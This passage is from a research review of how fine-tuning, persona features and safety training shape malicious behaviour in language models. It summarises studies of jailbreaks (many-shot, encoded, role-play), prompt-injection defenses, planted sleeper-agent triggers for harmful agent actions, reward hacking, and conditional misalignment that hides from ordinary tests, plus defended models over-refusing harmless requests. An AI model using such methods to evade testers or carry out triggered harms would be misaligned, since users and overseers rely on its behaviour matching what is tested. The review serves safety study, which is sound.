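Here *b* is a constant, *dᵢ* is the fixed direction of feature *i*, and *aᵢ* is how active that feature is at a given token. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, but only 64 could be active at once. The researchers trained it on the base model's middle-layer activations, then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.

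The researchers averaged each feature's activity over 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased it. A feature can become more active without affecting behavior, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the steering weak enough that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and picked the ten features that controlled misalignment best.

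The strongest latent was number 10 in the ranking, which OpenAI named "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include German airmen joking about shooting at a crowd during the Second World War and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction. In chat data, it was most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an abnormal character.

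Steering toward the toxic persona latent made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, although some answers broke off or made little sense. Steering away from it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on the model trained on bad legal advice. The latent was more active in every misaligned model the researchers examined than in any aligned one.

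The change was gradual. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent was already clearly more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

The malicious behavior also involved more than one persona. Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while steering it toward a satire feature led to more factual errors.

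Retraining on about 120 good examples removed nearly all the misalignment on the main test, but on a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior were still above their original levels after 180 training steps. The model retrained on correct health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples on another subject seem to suppress the bad persona more than the specific habit that brought it out.

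### Persona features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open chat models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They trained a second copy on good answers about the same subject and subtracted its feature activity from the first copy's, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out.

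Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. Of those that did, bad fine-tuning strengthened the ones for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened the ones for refusals, empathetic language and the identity of an AI assistant. The researchers chose about 30 candidate features per model and steered the well-behaved copies with each one. In the table, a feature is successful if steering with it produced misaligned answers while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

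| Model | Successful features | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The 62.1% comes from a single Gemma 3 feature that activates on attempts to turn a chatbot into an "uncensored" or evil version of itself. When steered with it, the model described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. The other models' best features had much weaker effects. Random features from the same pool almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the effect doesn't come from steering in general.

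Strengthening the features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. In Llama, boosting a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, boosting a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut them from 27.5% to 1.3%. A model can therefore become malicious partly because its assistant character has weakened. Safety training is more likely to have built parts of that character than a malicious one, since malicious characters are common in ordinary text.

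### Tracing the features to text

To find out what kind of text the features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web documents, split evenly across 24 topics, through the models. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity and examined the top 1,000.

Many of these documents were about villains, manipulation or domination, including fan pages for fictional characters and first-person accounts of abuse. The link to villains was clearest for Gemma 3's jailbreak feature. Sarcasm features activated on mocking or cynical writing about almost any topic, so some of the relevant text wasn't openly harmful.

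The researchers then tested whether fine-tuning on such documents could make a model misaligned. Fine-tuning on the raw documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases. For three features, they also turned the documents into answers to made-up requests, keeping the human authors' content and tone. Fine-tuning on these produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and at that rate 32% of answers were incoherent. Misalignment was higher when GPT-4o mini used each document as inspiration for a new request and answer. Fine-tuning on these examples produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with 5% incoherent. Examples inspired by random documents had a smaller effect.

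Vetter and colleagues suggest that bad fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant role instead of teaching the model a new one. This would explain why stories about villains are less effective than examples of an assistant behaving like a villain. But the experiment doesn't separate the question-and-answer format from the style of AI-written text, and either could have caused the difference.

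The tracing is also indirect. The four models' pretraining data isn't public, so the million documents were a substitute, and a document that activates a feature didn't necessarily help create it. Web text about unlocking chatbots exists largely because developers trained earlier chatbots to refuse, so even what a model learns about jailbreaks in pretraining could be an indirect result of other models' safety training.

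A more basic limitation of both studies is that their autoencoders had a fixed set of features, so they could show which features had grown stronger or weaker but could not reveal new ones. OpenAI's autoencoder, for example, learned its features from the base model and would miss any that safety training had created. Its results are good evidence that the toxic persona existed before safety training, but weak evidence that safety training added no new features.

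### Following one direction through training

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced for chat models in 2025, make it possible to test when a character trait appears. The researchers instruct a model to show a trait, such as being evil, and then its opposite. A second model checks that the answers follow the instructions and make sense. The persona vector is the difference between the first model's mean activations for the two sets of answers.

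Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted this to base models, which don't reliably follow instructions. They described a character called Alex as cruel or kind and had the model continue sentences about what Alex would do, for instance after finding a neighbor's wallet. They computed vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B and steered with

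h + cμ(v/‖v‖)

where *v* is the persona vector and μ the average length of the activations in the steered model. A strength of *c* = 0.1 therefore always adds a vector one-tenth as long as a typical activation. This matters because activations can grow or shrink during training, which would otherwise distort comparisons between stages.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. After 12 billion tokens, the vector for evil was already about as effective as it ever became. Earlier versions of the model wrote too poorly for the method to work, so the trait may have formed sooner. In the finished base model, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 12.7 out of 100, a clear but modest effect.

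Vectors from early in pretraining also worked on the finished chat model. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final pretraining vector. That is low but far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The vectors came from text about Alex, a human character, yet changed how the assistant behaved. These results are the best evidence against the claim that safety training creates the representation of malice.

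Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the base model and three later stages of the chat model with the same pretraining vectors. At a fixed steering strength, the effect of the evil vectors rose after supervised fine-tuning, fell after DPO, and fell slightly more after reinforcement learning. Preference training therefore made evil harder to elicit at that strength.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise after supervised fine-tuning to vectors being easier to compute from chat models, but that can't be the reason here, because all the vectors came from pretraining. The rise might instead come from the question format, which differed between the chat models and the base model. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches much besides safety, so we can't tell from this result what its safety examples did.

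A second open model, Apertus 8B, gave similar results overall, though its chat training generally weakened the vectors less. The exception was evil, where vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. A trait's direction can therefore appear early in pretraining but later change enough that an early estimate stops working.

### What lies opposite the assistant?

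Nardo conjectured that training a good character makes its exact opposite easy to reach. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the assistant sits among other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a demon, and answer 240 questions with five different instructions per role. They then averaged the activations over each role's successful answers to get a vector for that role.

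The assistant axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary answers minus the average of the role vectors. Roles such as evaluator, consultant and teacher lie toward the assistant end, and roles such as bard, ghost and hermit lie toward the other. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim a human or invented identity. Strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, so the opposite end of the axis is closer to an eccentric performer than to a villain.

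Leaving the assistant character still carries a risk. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 jailbreaks that told the models to play a harmful character. The jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a jailbreak. Steering toward the assistant substantially reduced the harmful answers, and steering away increased them slightly. The choice of character also mattered, since the demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

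A method called activation capping shows how much of the harm depends on this axis. It leaves an activation alone if its score along the axis is at least τ, a limit based on the model's usual range. Otherwise it raises the score to τ:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

For example, if *v* has length 1, the score is 2 and τ is 5, capping adds 3*v* and raises the score to 5. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama this way cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

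The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models toward the assistant and had them complete "My job is to", the completions more often described helpful human jobs such as therapist or consultant, and the association with being an AI came later. In long conversations, the chat models didn't simply get stuck away from the assistant. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well but was a poor predictor of how far it would move from its previous position. This is hard to reconcile with Nardo's claim that the bad character is an absorbing state, although the latest message also reflects the conversation so far.

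Steering can also increase one harmful trait without increasing another. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with three features, related to manipulation, ignoring social expectations, and acting without consequences. The model's average score for antisocial choices across 12 workplace and social scenarios rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale of 1 to 5. It became more willing to exploit people and retaliate, but no more willing to deceive them.

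Those scenarios included only two deception questions, so this is limited evidence. A separate deception test also showed no change, but it may not have been sensitive enough, since its results didn't change even when the researchers told the model to be manipulative. That instruction did raise the scenario average to 4.83, which is possible only if the deception scores rose too. Telling the model to play a bad character thus produced a wider range of bad behavior than steering with these three features did.

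### Selecting a character and changing it

The idea that safety training selects a character is now called the persona selection model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. Like Evans, they predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer. On this view, the model can already simulate villains, so safety training doesn't need to create an opposite to the assistant.

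Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and two later results suggest that training does more than select an existing character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and none with polite ones. In other experiments, the assistant picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, while a dismissive persona picked them up more readily from dismissive characters. Training can therefore give an existing character new traits, and those traits seem to spread mainly between similar characters.

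In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) found a preference for harmless tasks that was nearly absent before chat training. (This is not the Nguyen who compared jailbreaks before and after preference training.) In the test, a user's unfinished message says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the model predicts how the coin landed. Base models treated the coin as roughly fair, but most chat models leaned toward the result that led to the harmless task. In Olmo 3.1 32B, this preference appeared at the DPO stage. It didn't appear in a related reasoning model whose DPO data compared the quality of reasoning instead of chat answers.

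Fine-tuning on harmful advice could reverse the preference. Llama 3.1 8B originally gave the harmless result a probability of 53.9%. After training on risky financial advice, this fell to about 41.5%, below the 50% expected from a fair coin. In a copy trained on reckless sports advice, the preference followed nearly the same pattern across layers as in the original model, but with the opposite sign. This looks more like a reversible switch than any result in the villain studies does.

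But the reversal happened only in Llama, which started with a weak preference. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B started at about 83% and 79%, and both still favored the harmless task after similar fine-tuning. A stronger preference may be harder to reverse, though three models are too few to establish this. Nguyen measured the models' predictions and didn't identify a new feature, so chat training may have produced the preference by connecting existing features in a new way.

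### How safety training could still make malice easier to elicit

Even if the villain comes from pretraining, safety training could change how strongly the villain features affect behavior. Suppose a model's share of malicious answers, *p*, depends on the steering strength *c* as follows:

log(p/(1 − p)) = s + gc

Here *s* sets how often the model is malicious without steering, and *g* is how much effect each unit of steering has. Safety training should lower *s*, but it could also raise *g*. The table uses made-up numbers to show why both matter.

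| Model | *s* | *g* | Malicious answers without steering | Strength needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | −5 | 10 | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| Safety training lowers *s* | −8 | 10 | 0.03% | 0.8 |
| Safety training lowers *s* and doubles *g* | −8 | 20 | 0.03% | 0.4 |

The last model is the easiest to turn malicious, but a test that only counts bad answers would not show this, because the model behaves as well as the second one in ordinary tests. This trade-off resembles the one in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, where training can make bad behavior rarer but also more distinguishable.

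To test whether safety training makes malice easier to elicit by steering, researchers could take a villain direction from a base model and apply it to two chat models built from that base, one helpful-only and one safety-trained. They would increase the strength in small steps, scaled to each model's activations, and record the lowest strength that makes a fixed share of answers malicious but coherent. If the safety-trained model needed less strength, safety training would have made malice easier to elicit this way. They should also recompute the direction in each chat model, because training may have rotated it and made the base model's version less effective.

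The Olmo experiment comes closest to this, and its drop after DPO suggests that malice became harder to elicit. But it used one fixed strength per trait and had no helpful-only version of the DPO stage. OpenAI has both a helpful-only GPT-4o and the toxic persona latent, so it could make the comparison directly.

Looking for features that safety training created requires a different tool. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. both point to crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. A crosscoder trained on the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of a model could reveal features present in only one of them. Researchers would then have to steer with any new feature to find out whether it can bring out malice or only affects refusals.

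## Prompts that get past safety training

Most people who misuse a chatbot can only write prompts; they can't retrain it or change its activations. How easily they can get a harmful answer therefore depends on how much effort it takes to find a prompt that works, which research on jailbreaks measures. That research has also produced the main rival to the idea that safety training creates a switch. In this rival view, safety training covers only part of what a model can do and competes with the rest of its training.

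### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, the prompt may include a harmless-looking instruction that the model can't easily follow while refusing. It may also supply the opening of a helpful answer, which a sudden refusal would be unlikely to follow.

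The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand and answer a request in a form that never appeared among its refusal examples. The weak refusals that Ifebi and colleagues found in languages with little training text fit this explanation.

Neither cause involves a switch toward harm created by safety training. When objectives compete, the push toward answering comes from helpfulness training, which a helpful-only model has also had. When safety training doesn't generalize to a request, the model responds as a helpful-only model would. In both cases, getting harmful answers from the safety-trained model should take at least as much effort as getting them from the helpful-only one. With such a switch, some prompts should draw more harmful answers from the safety-trained model than from the helpful-only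 one.

Wei and colleagues tested their explanation on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The table shows how often two models from 2023 gave a harmful answer.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| With rules on wording that conflict with refusing | 25% | 16% |
| With the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in an encoded form | 34% | 38% |
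| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods succeeds | 100% | 100% |

The reversed rules serve as a control because they add similar text to the request, but only the original rules, which conflict with refusing, produced harmful answers. Combinations of methods worked best, and they did about as well on 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this by hypothesizing that methods a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

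Training against role-play attacks seems to have made them harder to use on Claude, while leaving other kinds of attack open. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Of four popular role-play prompts, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. Claude even refused a harmless request presented the same way.

Encoded requests in the study succeeded on 34% of tries with GPT-4 and only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-4 was better able to read them. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoding, and 91% of its answers were unclear. The difference could be mistaken for a Waluigi effect, since OpenAI reported that GPT-4 complied with disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but learning to refuse more did not make GPT-4 vulnerable. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models will not solve the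 problem by themselves, since safety training has to cover each new ability.

Their explanation is weakened by the fact that almost any successful jailbreak can be described afterward as one failure or the other. It is more credible because the researchers used it to design new attacks that worked. But they had no access to the models' weights or training data, and no helpful-only versions for comparison, so they could not directly rule out a switch.

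### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) placed examples of an assistant behaving badly before the real request and measured how the number of examples affected the prompt's success. With Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests for violent or deceptive content, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 were enough for all five models they tested, which came from four developers.

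The effect followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = Cn⁻ᵃ + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, so a lower value means a more successful attack. *C* sets the curve's starting point, *a* sets how quickly the value falls as examples are added, and *K* is the floor. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, and *a* sets its steepness.

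Anil and colleagues tracked these numbers during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Safety training raised *C* but did not reduce *a*, and they saw no significant change in *K*. They then trained models specifically to behave well after up to ten bad examples, which also raised *C* and left *a* roughly the same.

The table uses made-up numbers to show how such a change affects the number of examples an attack needs to bring −log P down to 0.5, a probability of about 61%. For a one-word harmful answer and a *K* of zero, that number is (C/0.5)^(1/a).

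| Model | *C* | *a* | Probability after one example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 64 |
| After safety training | 8 | 0.5 | 0.03% | 256 |
| After much more safety training | 16 | 0.5 | 0.00001% | 1,024 |
| If training had also doubled the slope | 8 | 1 | 0.03% | 16 |

Each doubling of *C* quadruples the number of examples an attack needs, but that number is always finite, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to limit the length of prompts. Raising the floor, *K*, would work better. If training raised *K* to 2, the probability in this example could never exceed e⁻², or about 14%.

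The last row shows a hypothetical case in which training would make the behavior easier to elicit. The model looks as safe as the one in the second row when the prompt contains a single example, but it produces the behavior after 16 examples, where the untrained model needed 64. The theorem on prompt length allows for this, because training might make bad behavior more distinguishable as well as rarer. Anil and colleagues measured both the starting point and the slope, and found only the change that makes attacks longer. This is some of the most direct evidence against the claim that safety training makes harmful behavior easier to elicit through prompts.

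The evidence still has gaps. The tests of the specially trained models used at most about 30 examples, so they could have missed a slight steepening of the curve, which would matter only in much longer prompts. The researchers measured the probability of harmful answers written in advance. Reinforcement learning changes a model's style, which could make those exact answers less likely without making the model less willing to help. The researchers ran experiments to rule out one version of this problem, a general shift in how confident the model's predictions are. They also used a helpful-only model to write the bad examples but did not report its curve, which would have been the best baseline.

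The same kind of power law described how models learned from examples in tests of logic, trivia and common sense. Larger models, which learn faster from examples, also needed fewer of them for the attack to work. The attack therefore seems to use a general ability to pick up patterns from a prompt, so it is less likely to depend on anything models learned in safety training. It is also hard to prevent by training, since weakening that ability would make models worse at ordinary tasks.

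Changing the prompt was a better defense than changing the weights. When the researchers put warnings to the model before and after a 205-example attack, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead lowered it only to 54%.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute's testers broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but they had to invent a new one for the second, which took 40 times as much expert time. According to The Decoder, the Institute needed six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards.

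Jailbreaks have taken longer to find as developers have put more work into safety, from 10 minutes for the first system to hours for the best-defended systems now. Even 10 minutes is an increase, since a helpful-only model would presumably need no jailbreak at all. These times count against the claim that safety training makes harmful answers easier to get, at least through prompts.

But these times are for whole products, and the Institute credits the progress to real-time monitoring of conversations and faster fixes for known jailbreaks, as well as to new kinds of safety training.

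Testing one model on different subjects gives a rough idea of how much these additions matter. In a talk at a FAR.AI event, Davies described a model that the Institute's testers jailbroke in about 5 hours for biological misuse, but in only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the gap to safeguards that companies aimed at a narrow set of requests, which can mean separate classifiers, extra training or both. If classifiers account for most of the gap, ordinary refusal training may add only minutes. Testing the same model with its classifiers switched off would show whether they do.

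Greater intelligence doesn't explain the longer times. In a public competition the Institute ran with Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone is not a defense.

Training made jailbreak prompts less effective in both the many-shot experiments and the before-and-after comparison by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, neither of which has the problem of added filters.

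The Institute also reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. This fits the view that safety training blocks an ability without removing it.

Expert hours are an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak, because better tools can reduce them without any change to the model. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such attacks replace some of the expert's work with computation, so the hours needed may fall even if safety training keeps improving.

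### Do safety measures backfire?

Some recent papers report that safety measures made models behave worse. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, ran 1,584 simulations in which AI agents interacted in groups, and gave some of the agents extra instructions meant to make them behave safely. In English, groups with more instructed agents scored 1.84 standard deviations lower on an index of harmful group behavior, but in Japanese they scored 0.77 standard deviations higher. The instructions helped in eight of the 16 languages and either did nothing or backfired in the rest.

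Fukui put these instructions in the prompt and did not train any models, so the results concern how finished models react to being told to behave well, which may differ from the effect of safety training. The index also measures how a group behaves, not how much effort it takes to bring out a forbidden behavior. Even as a finding about prompts, the Japanese result is uncertain because it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038) and, when Fukui compared three families of models, the benefit in English held for all of them but the harm in Japanese occurred only in particular models.

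*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, a June 2026 position paper by Li and Zhao, argues that a model trained to resist attacks can be less safe than the model it started from. In its main example, the original model refused to delete a user's account when someone presented the deletion as a test, but the defended model deleted it. The paper says such attacks succeeded 78% of the time.

The evidence comes from *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), which the same researchers published in March. It studies defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. One defense, StruQ, trains the model to separate trusted instructions from other text. Another, SecAlign, uses DPO to train the model to prefer answers that ignore the hidden instructions. The researchers tested both on 289 attacks and 61 harmless requests.

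| Model | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B with StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% |

The researchers chose their 289 attacks in a way that makes the defended models look worse even if they are not, so the defenses may have been less disastrous for Llama than they seem. They chose 160 of the attacks because an original model had refused them and a defended model had complied, and the other 129 because they had got past several defenses. Suppose two models each refuse a random 80% of 1,000 attacks. The first will refuse and the second comply on about 160 of them. A test using only those 160 would score the first model at 100% and the second at 0%, although they are equally safe.

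Li and Zhao acknowledge that they selected these attacks to reveal types of failure, not to estimate how well the defenses work overall. The position paper omits this qualification when it cites the 78% figure, which is StruQ's failure rate on one category of the selected attacks. The results for Mistral are also mixed, since StruQ slightly increased the share of attacks that Mistral refused.

The experiment's appendix has a fairer comparison, on a larger set of 1,000 prompts, 500 of them attacks. Meta's version of SecAlign refused 68.0% of the attacks and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.6%, a difference of 58 attacks, which is too large to be chance. But the researchers had put the attacks in the user's message, which SecAlign trains the model to treat as trusted. When they moved the attacks to the part of the prompt reserved for untrusted text, the defended model also refused 79.6%.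 Li and Zhao object that developers can't always tell in advance which text to mark as untrusted. This is a fair criticism of the product, particularly when users paste in text from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the training created a weakness to attacks in general.

The comparison also uses the wrong baseline for testing whether safety training makes harm easier to elicit. The main text describes the original models as having no safety training, but the appendix identifies them as the chat versions and says Llama 3's training included RLHF. The experiment adds a specialized defense to models that already refuse many harmful requests. Li and Zhao did not train a control copy on the same amount of ordinary data, although Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Li and Zhao's results support the more modest conclusion that further training can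 damage a model's existing safety training, which is similar to the conclusion from the DPO experiments on near-identical refusals.

Simeon Campos (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, argues that guardrails strong enough to resist determined misuse make models "paranoid" near forbidden topics, so they act against their users there. This is his opinion about a single incident involving his cofounder. He proposes experiments to test it but reports none.

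## Training that hides misbehavior behind a cue

A model can pass every test its developers give it and still misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a cue appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise, then gave them safety training. The misbehavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In the adversarial training, they found prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. This seemed to teach the models to recognize the cue more precisely instead of removing the misbehavior.

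The same trigger brought out the behavior before and after the safety training, so this result does not prove that safety training backfires, though it is sometimes taken that way. The training failed to make the behavior harder to elicit for someone who knew the trigger, but it did make the behavior harder for everyone else to find. Testers who didn't know the trigger were therefore more likely to miss the behavior.

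Planted triggers are not always so durable. A replication with Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of model, the optimizer and other training details. It concluded that robust triggers may be harder to plant than researchers had assumed.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a way to remove a trigger without knowing what it is. They trained Qwen3 8B, as an agent with access to tools, to take actions such as deleting files or transferring money when it met a trigger. They then planted a second trigger and trained the model to ignore it, hoping that the original would disappear too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second trigger erased about 56% of the originals, and training the model to ignore it removed nearly all the rest. Triggers planted in groups of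 two to four were harder to erase, and planting the second trigger removed only about 36% of them.

In one variant, Huang and colleagues trained the model to announce that it had noticed the second trigger and then decline to act on it. The model still recognized the trigger every time but almost never carried out the harmful action. A model can therefore recognize a cue without acting on it, much as it can recognize harm without refusing, although here the training rewarded the recognition.

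### Remedies that leave a cue behind

A model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted. *Conditional misalignment* tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow training on narrow bad examples. The remedies were mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterward, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behavior seems acceptable. All three could eliminate or nearly eliminate misalignment on the usual test questions, but it returned when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the training data.

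In one experiment, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, and it gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they asked it what to do on a boring fishing trip instead of a boring road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In the experiments with insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a piece of Python code.

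| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
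| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies a control in the original insecure-code experiment, where training on insecure code seemed harmless if the code was requested for a class. GPT-4.1 trained this way misbehaved, but only when a question mentioned preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

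Evans's point that nothing in the insecure code discourages malice elsewhere also explains these results. Adding good chat answers discourages the model from learning a character who is always malicious, but it can still fit the whole mixture by learning one who is malicious only around code.

The remedies still made misaligned answers harder to elicit. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt evoked coding. Models trained on the mixtures gave them far less often in both conditions, though the comparison is rough because the prompts were not all identical. Later training on good answers worked best. A rate of 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). The larger danger is that a developer who sees a clean result on the usual questions will conclude that the misalignment is gone.

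Something similar has happened in more realistic training. *Conditional misalignment* cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) on models that had become misaligned from learning to cheat on programming tasks. After safety training on chat conversations, the models no longer showed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where they worked as agents.

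### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Rewording the training prompts is the least intuitive of these remedies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied training data that teaches a useful skill and a bad habit together. They added an explicit request for the bad habit to each training prompt, then left the request out when they used the model. Models trained this way picked up less of the habit and kept most of the skill.

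Training changes a model most when the model gave the training text a low probability. This is why refusal training mostly changes the first words of an answer, and the method should work for the same reason. If the prompt contains a request for a cheating solution, the model is already likely to produce one, so training on that solution changes the model little.

If this explanation is right, the prompts that bring out the habit most strongly before training should give the best protection. Wichers and colleagues tested this prediction in all four of their settings.

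| Skill in the training data | Bad habit in the same data | Model | Correlation between eliciting the habit and preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving programming problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving a higher score because a review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
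| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insulting the other person | Qwen2 7B base | 0.69 |

Instructions about something unrelated, such as which programming language to avoid, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The base version of Qwen2 7B was an exception to the pattern in the programming setting. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet some still protected it. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the base model was poor at following instructions. Changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction made the method much less effective, and in some cases longer training weakened the protection.

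Inoculation could make a bad behavior easier to bring out on request, since the model practices it whenever the prompt asks for it. The evidence is mixed. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing than copies trained without inoculation to follow instructions asking for the bad behavior. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, also complied with more harmful requests in general. But the model trained on insulting Reddit replies was less abusive when asked to be mean.

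*Conditional misalignment* found stronger side effects. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The model behaved well without a system prompt, but became misaligned when told to be truth-seeking or honest. Those same two instructions did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code.

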